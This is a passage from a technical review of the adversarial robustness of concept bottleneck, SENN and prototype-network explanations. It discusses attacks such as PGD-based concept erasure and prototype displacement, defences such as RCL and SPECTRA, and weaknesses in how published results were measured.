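| Black crown | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Red belly | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Webbed feet | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Model A has four small changes, all across 0.5. Model B has three larger ones, none of which crosses it.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | More robust |
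|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between score vectors | 0.20 | 0.54 | A |
| Average absolute change | 0.04 | 0.09 | A |
| Share retained | 60% | 100% | B |
| Share introduced | 40% | 0% | B |
| Jaccard similarity, threshold 0.5 | 0.43 | 1.00 | B |
| Jaccard similarity, threshold 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.67 | A |
| Local Lipschitz estimate, constant class weights | 0 | 0 | Tie |

The threshold of 0.5 exaggerates the changes in Model A, whose probabilities for four concepts were close to 0.5 from the start, and hides the changes in Model B, whose probability for the striped back fell from 95% to 55% but stayed above the threshold. Raising the threshold to 0.6 reverses the ranking by Jaccard similarity.

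Which ranking matters depends on what the user sees. If the interface shows only a list, the user sees four attributes change with Model A and none with Model B. If it shows the scores, Model B's changes are more noticeable. A paper that reports Jaccard similarity should therefore give it at several thresholds.

### Random noise and worst-case search

Every measure so far also depends on how the tester picks x′. An average-case test draws random perturbations and averages the result. For example, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola add Gaussian noise to an image in one experiment and compute the same kind of ratio without the maximum. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* mentions a study of SHAP that shuffled feature values, replaced some with the median, or added Gaussian noise. Such tests show how ordinary disturbances like sensor noise affect an explanation, whereas a worst-case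 search such as PGD shows how much an attacker could change it.

The gap between random and worst-case changes grows with the number of inputs. Suppose a concept score is a weighted sum of n pixels, with every weight equal to w or −w, and each pixel changes by ε or −ε. If the signs of the changes are random, most of them cancel and the score typically moves by about εw√n. If an attack chooses the signs so that every change pushes the score in the same direction, the score moves by εwn, or √n times as far. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels, the worst case is 28 times the typical random change. Real networks aren't linear, but the example shows why an explanation that is stable under random noise can still change a lot under an attack.

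Taking the maximum over random perturbations is closer to an average-case test than to a worst-case one. Yeh and colleagues estimate max-sensitivity by random sampling, and Agarwal and colleagues generate 50 perturbations for each test point. A few dozen random draws in a space of hundreds of pixels will almost never come near the true maximum.

A weak search makes a model look more robust than it is. Sinha and colleagues found that an ordinary attack that ignored the concept scores erased 1% of the targeted concepts in a jointly trained CBM on CUB, while an attack aimed at those scores erased 66%. The search should therefore target whatever the measure records. If the measure only counts concepts that cross 0.5, the search should target the underlying scores instead, as Sinha and colleagues' attacks do.

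A fair comparison also needs searches of similar strength. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola could follow gradients through SENN, but they had to treat the post hoc methods as black boxes and limit the search to 40 trials for LIME and 200 for the others. The weaker search made the post hoc methods look more stable than they were, which put SENN at a disadvantage. LIME may have been at a disadvantage too, because it estimates each explanation from random samples, 100 in these experiments. Two explanations of the same input can therefore differ, and dividing that difference by the size of a tiny perturbation gives a large ratio. Running LIME twice on the unperturbed input would show how much of the ratio is due to sampling.

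Even a strong search can stall, so a tester should add steps and random starting points until the largest change found stops growing. Only a mathematical certificate can rule out a larger change.

### Stability and faithfulness

If a network outputs "striped back, brown wings" for every photograph, its explanations are perfectly stable but carry no information about the input. Yeh and colleagues prove that the explanation with the lowest possible sensitivity is a "vacuous constant explanation". A stability score therefore needs to be paired with a measure of faithfulness, which is how well the explanation matches what the model does.

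Their measure, infidelity, uses the explanation to predict the effect of a substantial change I to the input, and then compares that with the actual effect:

infidelity = average of (Iᵀe(x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)))².

Suppose f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂, and the test lowers either x₁ or x₂ by 1. The output falls by 3 when x₁ is lowered and by 1 when x₂ is. An explanation that always gives the relevance scores (2, 2) predicts a fall of 2 each time, so its infidelity is 1. One that always gives (3, 1) has an infidelity of 0. Both explanations are constant, so no stability measure can distinguish them. The second is constant because the model is linear, so a constant explanation isn't always a bad one.

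Yeh and colleagues found that averaging an explanation over nearby inputs usually made it both more stable and more faithful, as long as the averaging was moderate. But infidelity depends on which changes to the input the tester includes. An explanation that is accurate for small changes to single pixels may poorly predict the effect of removing a whole square of the image.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola test SENN's faithfulness by setting the relevance score of one concept at a time to zero, measuring how far the predicted class's probability falls, and correlating these drops with the relevance scores. This avoids blacking out pixels, which creates images unlike any in the training data. However, the test is easy for SENN to pass, because removing a concept lowers the class score by exactly θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x). The result shows that the model uses its concepts as stated, but not that a given concept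 represents what it appears to, such as diagonal strokes.

A CBM has the same limitation, since its scores can be stable without describing the image. A CUB model that infers a bird's attributes from its species would give the same attributes whenever it recognised the species, even if the perturbation changed the colour of the bird's wings. Comparing the scores with labels for the individual image, before and after the perturbation, would reveal this, but CUB's species-level labels can't be used for that comparison.

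## Testing attribution-based and prototype models under perturbation

### SENN against post hoc methods

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared SENN's stability with that of seven post hoc methods. Three of them (LIME, SHAP and occlusion) query the network on altered inputs, and the other four (saliency maps, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation) work backwards through its layers. The comparison used the local Lipschitz estimate, which is lower for more stable explanations, and SENN scored consistently and substantially lower than all seven. The paper shows the scores only in a chart, without exact figures.

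The unequal searches made the post hoc methods look more stable than they were, so an equal search would probably have widened SENN's lead. The search for SENN used gradients, while the searches for the post hoc methods used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the trials so far and uses it to choose the next one. LIME was given 40 calls and each of the others 200, or about one call for every four of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image.

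A more serious problem is that the scores use different units. SENN's score divides the change in relevance by the change in the concept scores, while the post hoc scores divide by the change in the input. If a perturbation moves the pixels by a distance of 1 and SENN's concept scores by 5, the same change in the explanation counts for a fifth as much in SENN's score. This affects MNIST, where SENN learned its concepts. On COMPAS and the other tabular datasets, SENN used the raw features as concepts, so every method divided by the same quantity and the comparison is fairer.

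SENN's training also penalises something very close to what the test measures. When Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola increased the penalty's weight on COMPAS and a breast cancer dataset, the explanations became more stable. Accuracy often rose too, although they report a trade-off between stability and accuracy as the weight varies. The penalised model gave consistent explanations for the two COMPAS records that differ only in whether they list the person as African American. However, the test covers only the relevance scores.

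### Moving the concepts while the digit stays the same

Zheng and colleagues attacked the concept scores instead. They trained a SENN with 12 concepts on MNIST, using the original code, and chose an image x and a target image xₜ of a different digit. They then used PGD to look for a perturbed image x* that minimises

‖h(x*) − h(xₜ)‖ + λL_y(f(x*), y),

with no pixel more than 0.3 from its original value. The first term pulls the concept scores towards the target's. The second is the classification error for the original digit y, which discourages any change in the prediction. (This λ sets the balance within the attack and has nothing to do with SENN's penalty.)

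In the main example, a perturbed 9 has concept scores close to those of a 2, but SENN still classifies it as a 9. The same happened across the test set, where a perturbed image's concept scores were typically closer to those of some image of a different digit than an unperturbed image's scores were to those of its nearest neighbour of the same digit.

SENN's penalty could not prevent this, because it limits how fast the relevance scores θ change relative to the concept scores h but doesn't limit changes in h itself. Keeping the predicted digit the same also constrains h only weakly. If θ stays fixed, the total for 9 must exceed nine other totals, and a wide range of values for the 12 concept scores satisfies those nine inequalities.

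Zheng and colleagues expected the relevance scores to respond as if the image were a 2, but the scores generally didn't change, and the paper doesn't explain why. The result suggests that the relevance scores, θ, determine much of the classification. If a perturbed 9 and a real 2 have nearly the same concept scores but different predictions, the difference must come from θ. The relevance network can produce this difference because it receives the whole image, not just the concept scores. A user who reads the concepts as the reason for the prediction would be misled about both images.

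Their other target was PrototypeDL, the prototype network with fixed weights, which they trained with 15 prototypes. The attack increased the distances to prototypes of the correct digit and reduced the others, again with a penalty for changing the prediction. The paper gives the distances for five images:

| Digit | Nearest prototype of the same digit, before | Same, after | Nearest prototype of any digit, after |
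|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.23 | 1.12 | a 0, at 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.73 | a 2, at 0.58 |
| 8 | 0.47 | 0.91 | a 0, at 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.78 | a 0, at 0.51 |
| 7 | 0.35 | 0.95 | a 7, at 0.95 |

Zheng and colleagues say that the smallest distances after the attack are to the wrong prototypes, which is true of four of the five. The model now classifies the image as a 2 even though the closest prototype is a 0. Before the attack, nearly every test image was closer overall to the prototypes of its own digit than to those of any other digit. Afterwards, the distances to the correct digit's prototypes and to those of the closest wrong digit had almost the same distribution.

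### How large a change of 0.3 is

On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a perturbation of up to 0.3 can shift a pixel by about 77 of the 255 grey levels, enough to cover a black background with visible grey specks. The digit remains legible because black pixels stay at or below 0.3 and white pixels at or above 0.7. Rounding every pixel to black or white would remove most of the perturbation.

Zheng and colleagues don't say which pixel scale they used for their perturbation budget, so the true size may be smaller. SENN's designers standardised MNIST by subtracting the mean pixel value and dividing by the standard deviation, which is about 0.31. If the budget applies after this step, it allows a change of only about 24 grey levels.

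A visible perturbation is less of a security threat because a person might notice it. It is still a fair test of the explanation, because anyone would read the perturbed image as a 9 and expect the concepts of a 9. A budget of 0.3 would be far too large for photographs, where testers commonly allow about 0.03.

The experiment covers only one simple dataset and two models, and Zheng and colleagues report neither a success rate nor the weight of SENN's stability penalty. They also did not show the altered explanations to users, who might not have recognised 12 unnamed concepts as those of the digit 2. The experiment shows that a SENN can keep its prediction and relevance scores while its concepts change, but not how often this would happen on larger images. They propose adversarially training the concept stage on images generated by their own attacks, but did not try it.

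### The gap for B-cos networks

Comparable tests of B-cos explanations are hard to find. *B-cos Networks* evaluates them with the grid pointing game, which arranges several images in a grid and checks whether the explanation for a class highlights the image that belongs to it. The game does not test whether the explanation still highlights that image after a perturbation.

*B-cos GNNs* (2026), which extends the design to graphs, notes that a unit's output can't exceed the length of its input vector if its weights have length 1. This limits the output but not how fast the explanation changes. With B = 2, a unit multiplies its weights by |cos α|, where α is the angle between weights and input. Suppose α is 60 degrees, so the multiplier is 0.5, and a perturbation of length 0.1 at right angles to the input turns it towards the weights. An input of length 1 turns by about 6 degrees, which raises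 the multiplier to 0.58, while an input of length 0.1 turns by 45 degrees, which raises it to 0.97. Units with short input vectors are therefore a likely weak point, though only a test on a whole network could show whether this matters. Such a test could use PGD to change the network's input-dependent weights while holding the predicted class fixed.

### A head prototype on the stomach

Prototype networks are a useful third comparison because people can check their explanations by eye. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that a ProtoPNet explanation makes sense only if the network assigns two patches a high similarity score exactly when they look similar to a person. They tested both directions of this condition on CUB.

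The first experiment used a correctly classified photograph and a prototype that the network had matched sensibly, such as a bird's head. It then used PGD to search for noise that lowered the prototype's similarity at the head and raised it somewhere else. The noise had a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale and covered only the relevant patches. In one example, the network matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than the head had originally received, but still classified the species correctly.

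ProtoPNet's similarity formula helps to explain why so little noise is enough:

similarity = log((d + 1) / (d + η)),

where d is the distance between the patch's features and the prototype's, and η is a tiny constant. The score is very steep when d is small. At d = 0.02 it is about 3.9, close to the value of 4 that Hoffmann and colleagues call very high, and at d = 0.2 it has already fallen to 1.8. An attack that shifts the features slightly can therefore reverse the ranking of two locations.

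To measure how often the attack works, the researchers applied it to 200 correctly classified images and tried to move each of the five strongest prototypes. They also tested adversarially trained networks.

| Backbone and training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Images with a moved prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 75.8% | 0.0% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial | 56.3% | 15.8% | 34.0% |
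| ResNet-34, standard | 79.6% | 0.0% | 93.0% |
| ResNet-34, adversarial | 58.8% | 24.2% | 27.0% |

The last column overstates the problem somewhat because it counts an image if any one of the five prototypes moves, even to a reasonable location. Even so, the standard networks failed on nearly every image. Adversarial training targeted the predictions, but it also made the explanations much more stable. It lowered accuracy by about 20 points.

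In their other experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues trained ProtoPNets on CUB after applying heavy JPEG compression to the images of 100 randomly chosen species. When they removed the compression from a test image of one of these species, the similarity scores dropped sharply, although the two versions look almost identical. With ResNet-18, accuracy fell from 80.2% on a test set compressed in the same way to 44.8% on the original one. The network had evidently learned to use compression to identify the species, but its explanations, which showed heads and wings, did not reveal this.

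The JPEG result isn't a clean test of explanation robustness because the predictions changed too. But it may matter more in practice, since images from several hospitals or cameras can easily differ in compression without any attacker. The repair also had a smaller downside. Compressing a random half of the training images brought ResNet-18's accuracy to 76.3% on the original test set and made the similarity scores much less erratic.

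### Pixels outside the box

ProtoPNet marks each match by drawing a box around the pixels with the top 10% of similarity values. The network compares prototypes with features from a late layer, and each of these features depends on a much larger part of the photograph. The match can therefore depend on pixels outside the box, although a user will naturally assume that it depends on what is inside.

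In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) measured how much a prototype's match depends on pixels outside its box. For each CUB test image, they took the prototype with the strongest match and used PGD to weaken that match by changing only pixels outside the box. If the match depended only on the pixels inside, the attack would have no effect. They tested ProtoPNet and three later designs: TesNet, which uses a different measure of similarity; ProtoPool, which shares prototypes between classes; and ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree.

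| Model | Box moved | Similarity lost | Rivals overtaking | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 13.5 | 76.4%, 68.2% |
| ProtoPNet, repaired | 8.5% | 1.7% | 1.6 | 76.5%, 74.0% |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 2.9 | 81.6%, 75.8% |
| TesNet, repaired | 9.0% | 0.1% | 0.4 | 82.6%, 81.5% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 4.5 | 80.8%, 76.0% |
| ProtoPool, repaired | 30.0% | 8.4% | 4.1 | 81.2%, 77.4% |
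| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 12.7 | 82.5%, 70.4% |
| ProtoTree, repaired | 20.7% | 1.7% | 6.2 | 82.9%, 78.0% |

"Box moved" is 1 minus the Jaccard similarity of the old and new boxes, and "rivals overtaking" counts the prototypes of other species that become stronger than the attacked one. The perturbation budget was 0.4, nearly 13 times the one Hoffmann and colleagues used if both are on the 0-to-1 scale. The attack did not hold the predicted class fixed, so in some cases the prediction changed along with the explanation.

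The first part of the repair covers random rectangles in half of the training images with grey or noise. The second runs each image through the network again with everything outside the matched region hidden, and penalises any difference between the two similarity maps. For ProtoPNet, the random rectangles alone cut the loss of similarity from 23.7% to 5.0% and raised accuracy to 78.6%. The penalty reduced that loss further, but it lengthens training by about 40%. Unlike adversarial training, the repair reduces accuracy little or not at all. But it trains the network to ignore pixels outside the matched region, so it may not stop an attack that also changes pixels inside that region.

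Sacha and colleagues also examined why some models resist the attack better. TesNet still resisted better after they removed its special training terms, so they credit its similarity measure, which projects the features onto the prototype instead of using the steep distance formula. The backbone also matters, since ProtoPNet lost 7.0% of its similarity instead of 23.7% with VGG16, whose features depend on a smaller part of the image. PixPNet, a later prototype network, restricts this area by design.

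A small area can't be the whole explanation, though. On the same benchmark, the new prototype network in *ProtoQuant* (2026) had a loss of similarity of 0.07 with a transformer backbone, which can draw on the whole image, and 6.80 with a convolutional one. Because the backbone alone can make such a difference, comparisons between prototype networks should use the same backbone.

### PIP-Net and milder tests

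PIP-Net, a prototype network from 2023, does best in two recent comparisons. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025), its prototypes kept their locations and strengths better than any other model's under low-level image changes. *OPAL* (2026) proposes a competing design but finds PIP-Net the most stable under Gaussian noise on CUB. *OPAL* measures whether a prototype stays on the same annotated part of the bird, which is closer to what a user cares about than a change in a score.

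PIP-Net's training probably accounts for much of this, because it rewards the network for giving similar features to two altered copies of the same image. As with SENN, the test resembles the training objective. Both comparisons use ordinary disturbances, so they don't show how PIP-Net would perform against a search like the head-on-stomach attack.

Adversarial training has also helped prototype models for sound. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) attacks AudioProtoPNet, a version of ProtoPNet for sound recordings, and scores its stability, with higher scores being better. At an attack budget of 0.1, the score was 0.27 with ordinary training, 0.37 with training against attacks on the network's internal features, and 0.65 with training against attacks on its predictions. The score combines the stability of the predictions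 with that of the features, so part of the gain may come from better predictions rather than steadier prototypes.

### Birds explained by cars

In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) changed the model instead of the input. They trained ProtoViT, a prototype network with a transformer backbone, to recognise the bird species in the CUB dataset, then replaced its bird prototypes with the most similar patches from photographs of cars. After further training, the network classified birds by their resemblance to parts of cars.

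| Backbone | Accuracy with bird prototypes | Accuracy with car prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.7% |

The best model kept its accuracy above 85%. The DeiT-Small model recognised a least auklet mainly because the bird's eye resembled a headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. Other matches paired blue feathers with blue paintwork.

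High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the prototypes are meaningful. The DeiT-Small model has 2,000 of them, and that many similarity scores can identify an image even if the prototypes are arbitrary, much as distances to enough landmarks fix a position on a map. Similarly, Mahinpei and colleagues found that 100 meaningless concepts were enough for a concept model to separate odd digits from even ones. Baniecki and Biecek add that people tend to see the resemblance a display suggests to them. With bird prototypes, a match based only on colour would look like a sensible comparison of wings, whereas car prototypes make the weakness obvious.

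They conclude that prototype networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable". That conclusion goes further than the experiment, in which someone with full access to the model deliberately replaced its prototypes. The experiment doesn't show that the matches in an ordinary ProtoViT are equally superficial, or how the explanation responds to a small change in the photograph. The attack also depends on a training step, absent from PIP-Net, that ties each prototype to a real image patch. But Baniecki and Biecek found that someone who controls PIP-Net's training can plant a hidden trigger that changes its predictions while the displayed explanation conceals the cause.

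They recommend considering CBMs for applications where security matters, because labelled concepts can't be swapped for car parts and a false concept should be easier to spot. This argument is conceptual, and they did not test any CBMs.

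## Testing concept bottleneck models and training them to resist

Baniecki and Biecek recommend CBMs partly because a false concept should be easy to spot. Sinha and colleagues tested a more worrying case, in which a small change to the image alters the concepts without changing the predicted class. Their attacks succeeded at least about half the time on ordinary CBMs, and much less often on CBMs trained with a method they proposed. A 2026 paper reports a far larger gain from a different defence, but its headline figure cannot measure what it appears to measure.

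### Three attacks on the list of concepts

Each of the three attacks has to keep the predicted class the same:

- **Erasure** removes one concept that the model had counted as present.
- **Introduction** adds concepts that the model had counted as absent.
- **Confounding** removes present concepts and adds absent ones at the same time.

For example, in C-MNIST, the version of MNIST with 12 concepts, the correct explanation for a 6 is "is a 6" and "curved line". Erasure might remove "curved line", introduction might add "straight line", and confounding might do both. In each case, the model still predicts a 6.

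All three attacks search for a perturbation that maximises

αP + βD,

where P rewards keeping the class and D rewards moving the targeted concept scores in the intended direction. The weights α and β set the balance. An erasure search runs like this:

1. Record the predicted class and choose one concept that is present.
2. Work out, for each pixel, which direction lowers that concept's score while supporting the class.
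3. Move every pixel by 0.0001 in that direction.
4. Count a success if the concept's score falls below 0.5. Give up if the class changes, a pixel reaches the budget, or 1,000 steps have passed.
5. Return to the original image and repeat for the next concept.

Introduction and confounding run one search per image, with up to 5,000 steps, and target many concepts together.

The OAI knee model outputs the severity grade as a single number, so "the same class" has no exact meaning for this model. The attack penalises any change from the original grade, but Sinha and colleagues do not state how much change they accepted. Some of the attacks counted as successful on OAI may therefore have changed the grade slightly.

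### The test images and the filter

Sinha and colleagues drew 500 random test images from each dataset. They skipped images that the model misclassified and images whose concepts it predicted poorly, meaning a concept accuracy of 60% or less for C-MNIST and CUB, or a root mean square error of 0.6 or more for OAI. They do not make clear whether they counted the 500 before or after these exclusions.

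Skipping misclassified images makes sense, because an attack can do little further damage to an explanation that was already wrong. The concept filter is weaker than it looks, because every C-MNIST digit has only two or three of the 12 concepts, and a model that marked all 12 as absent would still score 83% or 75% and pass. The filter also depends on each model's own errors, so two models may be tested on different images. Comparing models only on images that all of them handle correctly would avoid this.

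### How often the attacks succeeded

The next table gives the share of present concepts that the erasure attack removed, averaged over three training runs. Sinha and colleagues propose the "Hybrid" schedule, which trains only the concept stage for the first half of training, then both stages together at a lower learning rate. RCL (robust concept learning) is their defence.

| Model | C-MNIST | CUB | OAI |
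|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Sequential | 44% | 56% | 54% |
| Hybrid | 51% | 59% | 54% |
| RCL, joint | 22% | 32% | 5% |
| RCL, hybrid | 18% | 23% | 1% |
| Joint, ordinary attack | 4% | 1% | 0% |

For the last row, Sinha and colleagues set β to zero, so the search ignored the concepts. This search erased almost no concepts, which suggests that a tester who attacks only the prediction will rarely find the images that spoil the explanation.

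With 5,000 steps instead of 1,000, however, the ordinary attack left the joint CUB model with only 77% of its original concepts in the introduction test. The 1% in the table is therefore partly due to the short search. The attack's objective is also unclear, because the printed formula for P lowers the score of the original class, while the printed algorithm raises it.

The other two attacks gave these results:

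| Model | Introduced, C-MNIST | Introduced, CUB | Jaccard, C-MNIST | Jaccard, CUB | Average change, OAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 114% | 33% | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Sequential | 71% | 30% | 0.44 | 0.23 | 1.06 |
| Hybrid | 102% | 31% | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| RCL, joint | 18% | 13% | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.0058 |
| RCL, hybrid | 13% | 23% | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.0019 |
| Joint, ordinary attack | 53% | 8% | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.21 |

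The Jaccard and OAI columns come from the confounding test. A higher Jaccard similarity means a more stable list. On C-MNIST, 114% means a digit with two true concepts gained about two false ones. On CUB, a similarity of 0.20 would mean that two lists of 20 attributes share only about seven.

The attacks as printed also contain mistakes. The algorithms raise the scores of concepts they are supposed to erase, and the confounding formula is correct only in the version Sinha and colleagues published in 2023.

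### Whether joint training is more fragile

Sinha and colleagues conclude that joint training produces less robust concepts than sequential training. They had expected this because a jointly trained concept stage also learns from the class error and can pick up spurious links between concepts and classes.

The erasure results support them on all three datasets. The gap is clear on C-MNIST (67% against 44%) and smaller on the others. On CUB the figures are 66% and 56%, which vary between runs by 7 and 4 points respectively. In the introduction test, the three-point difference on CUB is within the variation between runs.

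The OAI confounding test contradicts them. The attack moved the sequential model's concept values by 1.06 on average and the joint model's by 0.57. Even the least affected of the ten concepts moved more in the sequential model (0.35) than in the joint model (0.13). Sinha and colleagues do not discuss this result.

Leakage is one possible explanation. Margeloiu and colleagues found that joint training on OAI could put information about the grade into a single concept score. If most of a joint model's scores carry this information, it will be hard for a search to move all ten at once without changing the grade, and easier to move only one. Nobody has tested this. So far, the evidence supports only the narrower claim that joint training makes it easier to erase one concept at a time. Which training mode is more robust therefore depends on the test, which is another reason to include both as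 baselines.

The hybrid schedule's erasure rates are between those of the two older modes on C-MNIST and CUB and match the sequential model's on OAI, although Sinha and colleagues write that it beats both older modes "by a nontrivial margin".

### Robust concept learning

RCL applies adversarial training to concept predictions. For each batch of training images, an inner loop searches for perturbed images on which the model's predicted concepts are badly wrong, and an outer loop then updates the model to predict those concepts correctly.

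The inner search repeats the step

x̃ ← x̃ + ε · sign(∇ l(g(x̃), c)),

where x̃ starts as the training image x, g is the concept stage, c holds the true concept labels, l is the concept error and ε is the step size. Each step moves every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the concept error. The total change to any pixel has to stay within a budget.

The outer update then minimises

γL_Y + λL_C + αL_adv.

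L_Y is the class error and L_C is the concept error, both on the original image. L_adv = l(g(x̃), c) is the concept error on the perturbed image. Sinha and colleagues set α to 1 throughout. In the hybrid version, γ is 0 for the first half of training and 1 afterwards.

Suppose a bird has black wings and the model gives "black wings" a score of 0.9. The usual error for that concept is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, so ordinary training changes the model little. The inner search finds a nearly identical image on which the score is 0.3. The error on that image is −ln 0.3, or about 1.20, and the update raises the score on it and on others like it. Sinha and colleagues describe this as filling gaps in the training data, since no collection of photographs includes every kind of bird with black wings.

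Their pseudocode instead computes L_adv as the error of the predicted class on the perturbed image, l(f(g(x̃)), y), where f is the class stage and y the true class. Training on this term teaches the model to predict the right class from the perturbed image's concept scores, but doesn't directly require those scores to be right. A paper that uses RCL as a baseline should state which term it minimised.

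Adding RCL to hybrid models cut erasure from 51% to 18% on C-MNIST, from 59% to 23% on CUB and from 54% to 1% on OAI. The lists still changed considerably under confounding. RCL's best Jaccard similarity on CUB was 0.54. For two lists of 20 attributes, that would mean the attack had replaced six.

The stability also had a cost on clean images:

| Model | CUB species error | CUB concept error | OAI grade error | OAI concept error |
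|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 19% | 13% | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Sequential | 24% | 7% | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Hybrid | 21% | 11% | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| RCL, joint | 27% | 19% | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| RCL, hybrid | 28% | 18% | 0.45 | 0.53 |

RCL makes explanations on CUB harder to change, but they are more often wrong before any attack. Its 18% concept error means about 20 wrong attributes out of 112 on an unperturbed image, compared with about 12 for the ordinary hybrid model and 8 for the sequential one. Sinha and colleagues call the errors with and without RCL similar, which is fair for OAI, where the concept error fell a little, but not for CUB.

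### How far to trust the RCL results

An adaptive test would use a search designed to defeat RCL. Sinha and colleagues' tests were only partly adaptive. Their search targeted the concept scores and followed the defended model's gradients, which is much better than reusing perturbations made for another model. But they used the same search against RCL as against the undefended models, and it closely resembles the inner search that RCL trains on. They report no random starting points, alternative objectives or checks for whether the search stalled.

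Unlike standard PGD, the search stops as soon as any pixel reaches the budget, so it cannot look for better perturbations at the limit.

The results for larger budgets suggest that the search was missing perturbations. The table shows the percentage of concepts erased from CUB images, with budgets on the 0-to-1 pixel scale:

| Model | Budget 0.2 | Budget 0.4 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 65% | 99% | 99% |
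| RCL, hybrid | 23% | 31% | 36% |

With a budget of 0.5, a perturbation can turn every pixel mid-grey and wipe out the photograph. With that much freedom, some perturbation could probably remove the other 64% of the concepts and keep the class. On OAI, erasure stayed at 1% when the budget doubled from 10 to 20. Those budgets are small if they refer to the 0-to-255 scale, so RCL may be that robust on OAI, but a stalled search would produce the same result.

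With the printed settings, a thousand steps of 0.0001, the erasure search can move a pixel by at most 0.1, so it could not have reached a budget of 0.2 or benefited from an increase to 0.4. Yet success on the joint model rose from 65% to 99% between those budgets, so the actual settings must have differed from the printed ones. The main budget for CUB, 0.2, is also over six times the roughly 0.03 that testers commonly allow for photographs.

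A weak search that still erases two-thirds of a model's concepts is sound evidence of fragility, but these problems mean that the low rates for RCL are only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. A stronger test would also attack the defended model with perturbations found on the undefended one. If these worked better than the direct search, the defended model's gradients would be misleading the search.

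Sinha and colleagues varied the size of the perturbation but not its type. They did not test rotation, blur or compression, or perturbations limited by the total change across the image. Li and colleagues, who reuse the three attacks to test AGAIN, argue that retraining works against only a few types of perturbation at a time. Their results with retrained CBMs are consistent with this.

Later work also sometimes overinterprets the attacks. Zhang and colleagues cite them as evidence that a concept bottleneck can reduce robustness. But Sinha and colleagues compared CBMs only with one another, not with an ordinary network, so their results show that concepts are fragile but not whether the bottleneck makes predictions less robust.

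### A new class with the same concepts

Opsahl and Antun (2024) reversed the test in *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models*, looking for images that change a CBM's predicted class while its predicted concepts stay the same.

Their search is a version of PGD that pushes the prediction towards a wrong class. After each step, it checks whether any concept is close to changing and, if so, cancels or partly reverses the pixel changes that are pushing that concept. This worked for 57.4% of CUB test images, compared with 16.2% for plain PGD, which doesn't take the concepts into account.

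They also used ConceptShapes, their own set of synthetic images showing two shapes, with concepts such as the colour of the shapes or the background. The search succeeded on 35.5% of images in a five-concept version and 26.6% in a nine-concept version, only about four percentage points better than plain PGD in each case.

The higher rate on CUB may have to do with its 112 concepts, because many small changes can add up without any score crossing 0.5. Suppose each score shifts by 0.05 towards the wrong species and has a weight of 2. The total then moves by 11.2 with 112 concepts, but by only 0.5 with five. The CUB result also comes from a poor set of concepts. Opsahl and Antun found 15 or more concept errors in about half of their CUB images. They consider this about as good as random guessing, because so few attributes are present in any one bird.

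This failure is as serious for a user as erasure, because the model gives the same list of attributes as its reason for predicting two different species. A test that holds the class fixed cannot find it, so a thorough evaluation also needs to hold the attributes fixed and search for a change in class.

### SPECTRA and a distance of 4,200

Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, also studies attacks that change the class through the concepts, but measures how far the concept scores themselves must move. He proposes a defence, SPECTRA, and reports that it raises the smallest successful change from 0.46 to over 4,200.

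He trained CBMs on 15 CUB species with all 312 original attributes, using a linear class stage. For such a model the smallest change has a simple formula. Let c be the vector of concept scores, and let w and b be the weights and constant for each class. The lead of the predicted class y over another class t is

m = (w_y − w_t)ᵀc + b_y − b_t,

and the shortest move that removes this lead has length

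d = m / ‖w_y − w_t‖.

If the lead is 2 and the two classes' weights differ by (3, 4), then d = 2/5 = 0.4. The smallest d over all other classes is the size of the smallest successful change, and Sridhar calls its reciprocal the attackability score. SPECTRA adds −log(1 + d²), weighted by λ_s, to the training loss, which pushes d up.

| λ_s | Accuracy | Reported smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 0.46 |
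| 0.079 | 70.7% | 1.97 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.30 |
| 0.092 | 60.2% | 236.07 |
| 0.100 | 61.6% | 4,249.58 |
| 0.300 | 54.9% | 49,129,937 |
| 1.000 | 46.0% | 36,764,692 |

The figure of 4,249.58 cannot be the size of the smallest successful change to the concept scores. Every score lies between 0 and 1, so the Euclidean distance between two vectors of 312 scores is at most √312, or about 17.7. (For the usual 112 CUB concepts, the limit would be about 10.6.) A model with 61.6% accuracy on 15 species does not predict the same species for every image. If it classifies one photograph as an albatross and another as an auklet, replacing the first photograph's concept scores with the second's changes its predicted class, so the smallest successful change is at most 17.7.

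Even 14.30 is implausibly high. Two correctly classified birds of different species lie on opposite sides of the boundary between those species. Their distances from it add up to at most 17.7, or 8.8 each on average.

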